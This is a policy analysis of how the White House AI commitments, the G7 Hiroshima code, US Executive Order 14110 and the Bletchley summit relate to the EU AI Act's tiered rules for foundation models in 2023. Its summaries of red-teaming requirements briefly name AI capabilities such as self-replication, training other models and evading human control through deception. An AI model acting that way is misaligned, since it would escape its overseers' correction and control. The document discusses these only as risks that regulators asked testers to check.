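# How the G7 Hiroshima code and US Executive Order 14110 influenced the EU's compromise on foundation models

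## What was the EU negotiating in late 2023, and what would count as outside influence?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's lawmakers reached a political deal on it in December 2023. The law sorts AI by the risk of its use. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses in fields such as education and border control, and places few or no requirements on most other systems.

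Foundation models fitted this scheme badly. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. For example, the language app Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley both use OpenAI's GPT-4 for very different purposes (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models [CRFM], 2023). A law that regulates only uses covers the app and the bank but places few duties on OpenAI. In November 2023, disagreement over whether the AI Act should also bind the makers of such models, and how tightly, threatened to end the talks.

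Other governments were also working on AI policy in those months. The White House collected voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies in July and September. On 30 October the G7 group of large democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park two days later. The EU's December deal resembles these initiatives in several places. Whether they helped shape it depends first on what proposals the EU negotiators already had, and when.

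### The institutions and their opening positions

Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend it, and both must adopt the same text. When their versions differ, the three institutions negotiate in private meetings called trilogues, with technical meetings in between. The government holding the Council's rotating Presidency, which was Spain in the second half of 2023, negotiates for the Council. It can offer only what the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, who meet as the Permanent Representatives Committee, have authorised. Before a trilogue, it sends them a note that sets out possible compromises and asks what they would accept. These notes are among the best records of the negotiations.

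The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models or general-purpose AI (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). In December 2022, the Council added Article 4b on general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning products that can serve many purposes. Certain duties would apply to any such system that might be put to a high-risk use, and the Commission could adjust those duties later through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation.

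The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 applied further up the supply chain. Its Article 28b set duties for foundation models themselves, whatever their eventual use. The position passed by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The duties bound the providers of models, not their users, with additional duties for generative AI, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023).

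Neither position divided foundation models into a lighter and a heavier class. However, the Parliament's text included a precursor to the later compute threshold. It defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful AI model with computing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no number. The idea that the amount of computing might matter legally was therefore in an EU text in June, a month before the first White House commitments.

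A *tiered approach* puts light duties on all foundation models and heavier ones on the most powerful. In November the Commission replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), which Kohn and van Neerven treat as a new name for the same thing. The fullest draft definition is in a Presidency note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It defines a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks, however its maker releases it, and that others can integrate into many downstream systems. The same draft defines a floating-point operation (FLOP) as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store real numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations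 used to train a model, not the speed at which the machines performed them.

### A calendar of the two tracks

The table sets the EU talks beside the international events of 2023.

| Date | EU talks | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament adopts its position; first trilogue | |
| July | Second trilogue (18 July) | First White House commitments |
| September | | Further companies join the White House commitments |
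| 2–3 October | Third trilogue; Commission reportedly suggests two tiers | |
| 17 October | Presidency note describes tiers to the ambassadors | |
| 24 October | Fourth trilogue, with broad support for tiers | |
| 30 October | | G7 publishes its code; President Biden signs the US order |
| 1–2 November | | Bletchley summit and Declaration |
| 5–7 November | Spanish Presidency circulates draft obligations and an enforcement plan | |
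| 9–10 November | Large member states object; talks break down | |
| 18 November | France, Germany and Italy circulate their non-paper | |
| 19 November | Commission circulates a compromise text | |
| 28 November | Presidency note with full draft articles | |
| 6 December | Draft v4; fifth trilogue opens | |
| 8–9 December | Political deal | |

The session of 24 October produced general guidance on "enhanced" foundation models, according to IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), a report from the privacy professionals' association. Kohn and van Neerven went further, writing that a tiered approach seemed likely and that the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. The Spanish Presidency then turned the guidance into draft duties. The Presidency also proposed that the Commission alone should enforce them and that internal or qualified external teams should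 carry out adversarial testing of "high-impact" models, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

At the time of the 5 November draft, the Council side wanted the Commission to define the "most powerful" models through secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. President Biden had signed an order with a compute threshold six days earlier, but it had not yet led the Presidency to write one into the Act.

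The agreement then broke down. At a Council working-party meeting on 9 November, Germany, France and Italy turned against any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. In their non-paper of 18 November, the three governments proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. The Commission responded a day later with a text that kept the tiers but softened the duties. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023) still described the Council as divided, with its Presidency pressing for two tiers against those three members. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) reported that the last trilogue ran for 22 hours before the negotiators paused. They reached a deal at the end of that week.

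### The note of 17 October

The most important document for establishing the order of events is the Presidency's 17 October note to the ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as the November note. An annex describes "potential landing zones" on foundation models in prose, without draft articles. The note predates the G7 code and the US order by thirteen days.

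Under this plan, all providers of foundation models would have to document the model and its training, including the results of internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model behave harmfully), and evaluate it against standard benchmarks. After release, they would have to give information to the companies building on the model and let those companies test it. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to undergo regular red-teaming by outside testers vetted by a new AI Office, and run a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including systemic ones. Independent auditors working for the Office would check compliance with the transparency duties. Because the understanding of systemic risk was still developing, the Office would also convene these providers to draw up a voluntary code of conduct, which the Commission would endorse.

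The annex reserves the upper tier for very capable models, meaning those that can do more than the best models then available, in ways that researchers may not yet fully grasp. Because nobody could measure this directly, the Presidency proposed using training compute, measured in FLOP, as a proxy. A model that reached a set threshold would be presumed very capable, and its provider would have to notify the Office. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that the model was not very capable. The Office could also, exceptionally, place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, notably after an investigation prompted by a scientific warning. The Presidency gave no figure for the threshold. It suggested only that the threshold should match the compute expected of the best models released in 2024 or 2025, and that implementing acts should update it as models became more efficient.

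Compute could be supplemented by two other measures, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on the model. To allow those applications to be counted, companies registering a high-risk system would have to name the foundation model it uses. The plan also had a separate category for very widely used general-purpose AI *systems*, with provisional thresholds of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Providers of those systems would also face external red-teaming and risk mitigation, even if the underlying model was unremarkable.

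### What the dates rule out

The published G7 code and the signed US order cannot have given the EU the idea of tiers, because the Presidency had written it down, with a compute presumption attached, before either text was public. The idea is probably slightly older. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays a report that the Commission suggested two tiers orally at the trilogue of 2–3 October, and that "size could be a criterion" for distinguishing them. The report is third-hand, since Open Future, a think tank, was quoting a newsletter that quoted the French outlet Contexte, whose sources were anonymous. But the Presidency's note, written two weeks later, closely matches this account.

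The EU also had a precedent in its own Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms, which already reserved its strictest rules for the largest services. Gulf News, reporting from Brussels before the trilogue of 24 October, compared the plan for AI to the DSA. The Presidency itself described its vetted red-testers as built on the DSA's "trusted flaggers". Platforms must prioritise reports of illegal content from these organisations. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a think-tank blueprint for the AI Act dated 27 September, likewise proposed three tiers, with training compute as the working measure of how general a model's capabilities are.

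The inference has limits. People in Brussels knew of the G7's work before the code was published, because the Commission ran a stakeholder survey on the Hiroshima Process in October, to which the Brussels think tank CERRE (2023) submitted recommendations. Influence could also run from the EU to the G7, since CERRE urged the G7 to adapt the AI Act's risk-based approach and to develop "tiered, yet limited" obligations. The White House commitments were public in July, so timing does not rule them out as a source for the October note.

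The origin of the tiers also doesn't explain how they survived or what went into them. Most of the legal drafting happened after 24 October, in the weeks when the G7 code, the US order and the Bletchley Declaration were new. The October plan had no FLOP figure and no duties on providers concerning serious-incident reporting or cybersecurity. The draft of 28 November has all three. If outside texts influenced the AI Act, the evidence is more likely to be in these additions than in the tiers themselves.

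### Four kinds of evidence

The clearest sign of influence is a negotiating document that cites the outside text. In the October note, the Presidency listed among the AI Office's tasks support for international cooperation on testing, "such as the UK proposal for an international AI safety testing framework". This shows that the Presidency knew of British plans two weeks before Bletchley, though the passage concerns the Office's foreign contacts and not the duties of companies. A citation can also be used to support a view that someone already holds. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the non-paper appealed to the G7's Hiroshima principles, but Kohn and van Neerven attribute the three governments' change of mind to pressure from national AI companies. The lack of a citation is harder to interpret, since legal drafts seldom credit their sources. Here it is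 weak evidence against influence, because the October note did cite foreign law, including a Washington State statute on biometrics, but mentioned neither the White House commitments nor the G7.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the phrase is unusual. In June, the Parliament wrote of models adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The phrase "distinctive tasks" recurs in the note of 17 October, in the Council's definition that Kohn and van Neerven quote, and in the draft of 28 November. Few people would arrive at it independently, so its recurrence indicates that the later texts drew on earlier ones, in this case all from within the EU. "Red-teaming" is much weaker evidence because AI developers, researchers and officials all used the term in 2023, and two texts that contain it may have been written independently.

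Even matching numbers can come from a common source. The figure of 45 million people appears in the Parliament's position, as a trigger for joint investigations by national authorities, and again in the Presidency's October note, as a threshold for widely used AI systems. Both may have taken it from the DSA, which sets the threshold for a very large platform at 45 million monthly users, so the match doesn't show that the Presidency copied the Parliament. The same caution applies to 10^26 FLOP, which Stanford CRFM found both in the US order and in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a research paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Compute thresholds can also match by coincidence, because people tend to set them at powers of ten, and only a few powers of ten were plausible for the largest models of 2023.

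The remaining evidence is testimony from people who took part, which can reveal motives that no draft records. Much of it is anonymous, like the remarks of Contexte's sources, and the speakers had positions to defend. Once the G7 code and the US order had become famous, a negotiator could also easily remember them as more important than they had seemed at the time. Outsiders tend to see their own ideas in the result. Open Future observed that the Commission's two tiers resembled an approach it had suggested in July, but that could be true even if the Commission never read the paper. Statements made during the talks are therefore better evidence than later recollections, and statements against the speaker's interest are better evidence than claims of credit.

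The EU almost certainly borrowed a distinctive phrase or figure if it entered the EU drafts only after appearing in an outside text, it has no older source, and a negotiator or document identifies the link. If it has an older source that both sides could have read, the match alone shows only that the texts are similar.

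## What did the White House, the G7 and the Bletchley summit ask of AI developers?

Of the four initiatives, only the US order had legal force, and it required companies to provide information. The other three set out more for companies to do but were voluntary. The texts also overlap because officials reused one another's wording, and the EU helped write the G7 code. A phrase that appears in both the AI Act and the G7 code may therefore have come from the US or from the EU itself.

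### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises on 21 July 2023, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

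*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the White House's July commitments, contains eight promises under three headings. For safety, companies would have their own staff and outsiders red-team new models, and would share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. For security, they would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model.) For trust, they would help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do, give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, and build systems to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

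The red-teaming promise listed the risks testers would examine. They would check whether a model made it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities or copy itself, and what it could do when connected to tools or physical systems. They would also examine societal risks such as discrimination.

Where these promises concerned particular models, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Companies therefore did not promise to red-team the models they were already selling. The text also gave no way to measure overall power, which in practice left each company to judge whether its next model counted. A company that never expected to overtake GPT-4 would take on few obligations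 by signing.

Nobody was responsible for checking that the companies kept their promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The main safeguard was publicity, since the companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations and red-team results, except where disclosure would be dangerous. They intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

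The White House consulted twenty governments while developing the commitments. The published list includes France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but not Spain or the EU institutions. France, Germany and Italy, which later wrote the non-paper, thus knew about the American approach early, although the list doesn't show what any of them contributed. In the July text, the White House also promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

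### The G7 code

The G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima Process at their summit in May 2023. On 7 September, G7 ministers agreed to develop guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for developers of "advanced" systems, Clark and Newman (2023) reported for the news service MLex. The leaders endorsed both texts on 30 October. Both are part of a larger package that also contains an analysis of generative AI's risks and a programme of joint projects, according to the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). Digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*), five days before the EU's last trilogue opened.

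The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is open to companies, universities, charities and public bodies. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models, but does not define them or set a threshold. Unlike the White House commitments, it does not exempt models already on the market, and the actions it lists apply from design to use.

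Under the first two of the G7 code's eleven actions, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with internal and independent external testing at several points, especially before release. After release, they should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and keep records of reported incidents. Under the third and fourth actions, they should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, including the results of evaluations and red-teaming, and share information about risks and incidents with other developers, public authorities and researchers.

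Under the fifth action, an organisation should adopt and publish a risk-management policy, keep it up to date and train its staff to follow it. The sixth is to put in place physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, particularly for model weights. The seventh is to use watermarks or similar techniques, where technically feasible, to identify AI-generated content. The last four are broader and cover research on reducing risks, work on global problems such as climate and health, the development of international technical standards, and the handling of data, including personal data and copyright material.

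The code's wording gives developers a lot of discretion. On copyright, for example, organisations "are encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards". The firmest passage, in the introduction, rules out systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights, but the code gives nobody the power to decide whether a system does any of these things.

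The G7 code had no monitoring in 2023. The G7 governments promised only to develop proposals for it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later built a reporting framework at their request, as OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* recounts. The code also had no signatories on the day it was published, and the Commission expected to announce the first ones "in the near future". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had already objected, in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* (2023), that a person harmed by an AI system could not use the draft principles to complain to a regulator or go to court. Similarly, *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the code as "relatively high-level principles rather than concrete requirements" and notes that it doesn't apply to businesses that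 merely deploy AI.

### How much of the code came from Washington

Each of the eight White House promises has a counterpart among the G7's eleven actions. The other three G7 actions concern risk-management policies, technical standards and data, though the White House text also mentions standards in passing. The lists of risks for testers to examine are even more similar, as the G7 code repeats all five White House items in the same order and adds two at the end.

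| Risk to test for | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Adds nuclear weapons and a mention of non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Same, with nearly identical wording |
| Tools and physical systems | Effects of tool use, including control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
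| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models |
| Harm to society | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of privacy and data-protection law |
| Democracy and rights | No separate item | Disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights |
| Chain reactions | No item | An event whose effects spread through a city, a field of activity or a community |

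The G7 and White House texts share wording that is much harder to explain by chance than their similar concerns, since many people in 2023 worried about AI and biological weapons. In both, the item on cyberattacks ends by noting that these abilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and so may have a proper place in a product. Both suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws, and both call for watermarks that identify the service or model that produced the content but need not identify the user. One G7 paragraph begins "Organizations making these commitments", an odd phrase in a code that nobody had yet signed. The G7 drafters probably adapted it from "Companies making this commitment", which appears repeatedly in the White House text.

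Other evidence also shows that the G7 code borrowed from the July White House commitments. The White House had announced that month that it would pursue an international code, and as a G7 member the United States could propose its own text. Inflection, which had signed the July commitments, welcomed the G7 code on publication as one that "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July" (Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*). The company had an interest in presenting its earlier promises as the model for others, but the wording the two documents share supports its account.

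The G7 code and the White House commitments are therefore not independent sources. If a duty in the AI Act resembles both, the drafters may have found it in either text, and the second match adds little evidence of outside influence.

### The EU's own part

The Commission announced the plan for a voluntary code before the White House commitments, at a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, where ministers from the two sides coordinate policy. In Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, Commission Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager told reporters that the EU and the United States would draft a code within weeks and then invite companies to sign it. She presented it as a stopgap. Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) quotes her as saying that the AI Act would not take effect for two to three years "in the best possible case", while the technology was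 developing "by the month".

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken supported the idea and said such codes should be open to "all like-minded countries". Vestager hoped to bring in Canada, the UK, Japan and India, according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). The law blog Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) reported that the finished text would go to the G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal, and that Vestager wanted it to set non-binding standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency.

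However, the AI section of the meeting's formal record, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), doesn't mention a code. In it, the two sides agreed to put more emphasis on generative AI in their existing risk management work and to make that work complement the Hiroshima Process. At this stage, Vestager had announced the planned code and Blinken had publicly endorsed it, but there was no written joint commitment to it.

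According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the Commission had "actively worked with key international partners in the G7" on the principles and the code since first announcing its intention to do so in Luleå. The press release calls the principles "jointly developed by the EU with the other G7 members", and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the two texts reflected EU values. The Commission was claiming credit for the EU, but the institutional facts support its claims. The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the seven countries, von der Leyen subscribed to the leaders' statement, and the Commission's October survey on the draft principles helped form the EU's position in the G7 talks.

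The Commission's contribution to the wording is less clear. The G7's additions to the American list include data protection, human rights and disinformation, on which the EU had been legislating for years. These additions could plausibly have come from the EU, but Canada, Japan or the UK could also have proposed them, and no published draft shows who did. The safest reading is that the Commission helped launch the idea of an international code and negotiate it, while much of the text came from the White House.

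The Commission also insisted that the two tracks were separate. It told survey respondents that the G7 principles had "no impact" on the AI Act proposal or the ongoing negotiations, according to a copy of the questionnaire hosted by the accountancy firm EY. The statement was made during the talks, but it was meant to explain the survey's purpose to respondents, and the Commission had good reason to avoid suggesting that a G7 consultation could reopen a draft law. The statement does not rule out that Commission officials carried ideas from one negotiation to the other. The Commission was the institution best placed to transfer material in either direction, because it took part in both the trilogues and the G7 talks and wrote a compromise text on foundation models in November.

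### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies, and it needs a basis in an existing law to impose duties on private companies. Section 4.2 of this order relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President speed up and expand supplies for national defence, as Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explained. But the order as a whole had much wider aims than national defence. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, described it as driven by concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job displacement.

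The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applies the reporting duty to "dual-use foundation models". A model had to have several features to fall under this definition:

- It was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from raw data without human labels.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, and people could use it in a wide range of contexts.
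- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if safeguards blocked users from its dangerous capabilities.

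This definition depends on what a model can do, so a company might not know in advance whether its model would qualify. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and, until then, to apply a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The duty also covered companies that had not yet built such a model but showed that they intended to.

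These companies had to keep the government informed about three things. The first was their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model weights, and how the companies secured them. The third was how the model performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and what the companies had done to reduce the dangers. Separately, anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

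NIST had 270 days to produce its guidance. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had carried out on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These correspond to the first four items on the White House list. The fifth, harm to society, is missing, perhaps because it fitted poorly with a law on national defence. A company that had done no tests had no results to report, because the interim duty covered only tests that the company "has conducted".

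Under Section 4.2, a company could report alarming test results and still release its model. The section required no licence, set no safety standard that models had to meet before release, and gave the Commerce Department no power to block a release. The EU Presidency's plan of 17 October went further and would have required outside testing and risk mitigation for the most capable models.

The section also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. These reports could have included European developers, such as a French or German company that rented enough American computing power.

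The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from developers. When the EU negotiators reached their deal in December, they could read the order but had not seen how it worked in practice.

### The Bletchley summit

The EU and 28 countries, including China and six EU member states (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration is a political statement that places no legal duty on governments or companies.

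The Bletchley Declaration concentrates on "frontier" AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, along with some specialised systems that could cause comparable harm. GPT-4 would therefore count as frontier AI, although it fell outside the White House commitments. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and control dangerous capabilities.

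The declaration did not favour either laws or voluntary codes. The governments supported a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and noted that cooperation on codes of conduct could be relevant. They also accepted that countries might classify risks differently under their own laws. Governments could sign the declaration whether or not they wanted binding rules for foundation models, a question on which EU governments were divided in November 2023.

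On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments, the EU and ten companies discussed the testing of new models. China was absent. The companies included the French start-up Mistral AI, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other American firms. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement as chair of the session, sets out the group's conclusions. The participants accepted that new frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that models developed in their own countries were externally evaluated, and planned to share the results with countries where companies would deploy those models.

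The UK government presented this as a significant change, writing in its press release that companies would no longer be the only ones to decide whether frontier models were safe. The statement itself is weaker. The companies did not commit to handing over any particular model, and the governments mostly "plan" to act, "as appropriate" and under their own laws. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when, and described the US order as more concrete. The most tangible result was the UK's new AI Safety Institute, which was assigned to have evaluations ready for the next generation of models.

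If each country were responsible for testing the models developed there, most frontier models would be tested under American arrangements, and European authorities would depend on what the US government chose to share. But the statement preserved governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their territory, so the EU could take part and still have a law that bound American companies.

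### What became of the US order

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting duty quarterly. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 that day through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

Federal policy on advanced models then moved closer to the voluntary approach of July 2023. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its wider release, according to TechTarget. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in Biden's, but notes that it does not impose licensing or mandatory clearance. The G7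 code, which never had legal force, outlasted Biden's order. The EU and the United States jointly encouraged developers to apply the code in April 2024, according to USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, and it remains in use through the OECD's reporting framework.

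## How did each side in the EU talks use these initiatives in its arguments?

France, Germany and Italy cited the Hiroshima Process in the dispute over foundation models nineteen days after the G7 code was published. Their non-paper of 18 November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, refers to the G7 in one sentence, in which the governments wrote that codes of conduct for foundation models "could follow principles defined at the G7 level" and the approach of Article 69 of the draft AI Act. In the same weeks, supporters of binding rules cited the G7 code and the US order to argue for the opposite conclusion.

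### The case for self-regulation

The three governments started from the claim that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". On this view, the danger comes from using a model for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, and a law that sorts uses by risk already covers that. They wanted the Act to distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems and to regulate the systems.

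The three governments also opposed writing "un-tested norms" for foundation models into law. In the meantime, they proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct and mentioned the G7 principles as a possible source for the codes' content. Article 69 of the Commission's 2021 proposal offered a legal form for this. It encouraged companies to voluntarily apply the requirements for high-risk systems to lower-risk systems. The governments would have extended this approach to the models behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

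The non-paper's economic argument is brief and names no company. The governments warned of "unnecessary administrative burdens" that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate, and wanted European companies to do well in the global race for AI. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. Kohn and van Neerven report that Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha feared excessive regulation.

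The scheme's only compulsory part would require every developer of a foundation model to write and make available a model card, a document that describes how the model works, what it can do and where it fails. The card might give the number of parameters, intended uses, known limitations, and results of bias studies and security red-teaming. An AI governance body could draw up guidelines and check how developers applied them. Companies could report a developer's breaches to this body, which would make suspected violations public.

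No sanctions would apply at first. The EU could introduce them only after an observation period, whose length the governments did not specify, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct reported breaches. It would also first have to analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment. Because these conditions concern transparency, a developer would not have faced sanctions for a dangerous model if its model card was accurate.

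Press accounts differ on how compulsory the scheme was. The Decoder, relaying a Reuters report on a joint paper by the three governments, described voluntary rules that would bind any company that signed up. The non-paper is stricter about model cards, which it makes mandatory for every foundation model.

The governments rejected a two-tier approach without explaining why. According to The Decoder, an earlier proposal would have made the code binding only on major providers, mostly American, and the governments worried that this would reduce trust in smaller European providers. European developers may also have hoped to build models large enough for the upper tier. Cost alone is a poor explanation, because tiers would have spared small developers the heavier duties.

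### How much the G7 reference contributed

In their proposal, the governments wrote only that the codes "could" follow the G7 principles, a looser link than Agence Europe reported. They didn't propose adopting the G7 code as the European one or argue that its existence made legislation unnecessary. They cited current practice among developers for the content of model cards, the only compulsory element.

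Much of the G7 code would also have remained optional under the non-paper. The code calls for independent external testing, monitoring after release and protection of model weights, none of which the three governments proposed to make mandatory. They refused to single out the most advanced models in EU law, although the G7 had addressed its code to the most advanced systems. Their objection to untested norms also applied to the code, because it was less than three weeks old and nobody was monitoring whether companies followed it.

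The governments' main argument predated the G7 code. On 17 November, French President Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event by video that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). Le Monde (2023) had already listed Macron, Mistral and the French digital trade association Numeum among the critics of rules for general-purpose models on 23 October, a week before the G7 published its code. The code therefore gave France an international reference for a position its president already held, which may have made that position easier to defend.

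### What ministers and companies cited

The companies and trade associations that opposed the tiers made little use of the G7 code in their public statements. On 23 November, the trade association DigitalEurope and other national and European industry groups, 33 signatories in all, published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They supported the "recent moves by Member States" to limit rules on foundation models to transparency, and wrote that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". They mentioned neither the G7 code nor the US order.

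Their main evidence on cost was a figure of more than €300,000 for a company with 50 employees that places one AI-enabled product on the market. The figure comes from a study supporting the impact assessment for the Commission's original proposal, which had no duties for foundation models, so it is a poor guide to what the disputed rules would have cost. Stanford CRFM assessed each item on its own list of transparency duties for foundation models and judged the extra cost to be minimal or modest, since developers already collect most of the information. But its estimates were informal and excluded lawyers' fees, and the researchers could not estimate the cost of the duties in their upper tier.

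German and French employers took a similar position to DigitalEurope. Their main federations, the BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (17 November 2023). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, endorsed the three governments' proposal. It argued that a model's size doesn't determine its risk, and that a provider can't foresee or fully prevent the effects of what others build on its model.

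DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) was the closest that a large industry coalition came to citing the G7. The signatories, who included associations representing large American technology companies, asked that any duties for foundation models "take into account the ongoing multinational and multi-stakeholder fora", but did not say which forums they meant.

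One likely reason for this silence is that the G7 code was awkward for industry to promote. In the *Joint letter from European industry players*, which the Portuguese business confederation CIP published in November 2023, companies told the negotiators that compulsory external testing before and after release, regardless of risk, would be unworkable. The G7 code recommends independent external testing, so a company that held up the code as the proper standard would probably have been asked why it objected to the same practice in the AI Act.

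While the rules on foundation models were still in dispute, the German Chambers of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) argued in a position paper that the G7 code should not replace important legal transparency requirements, which must also apply to foundation models. DIHK called for a moderate approach that would neither release the developers of these models from all responsibility nor overregulate the start of the supply chain. Many of its members buy AI rather than develop it, which may explain why it wanted developers to disclose more.

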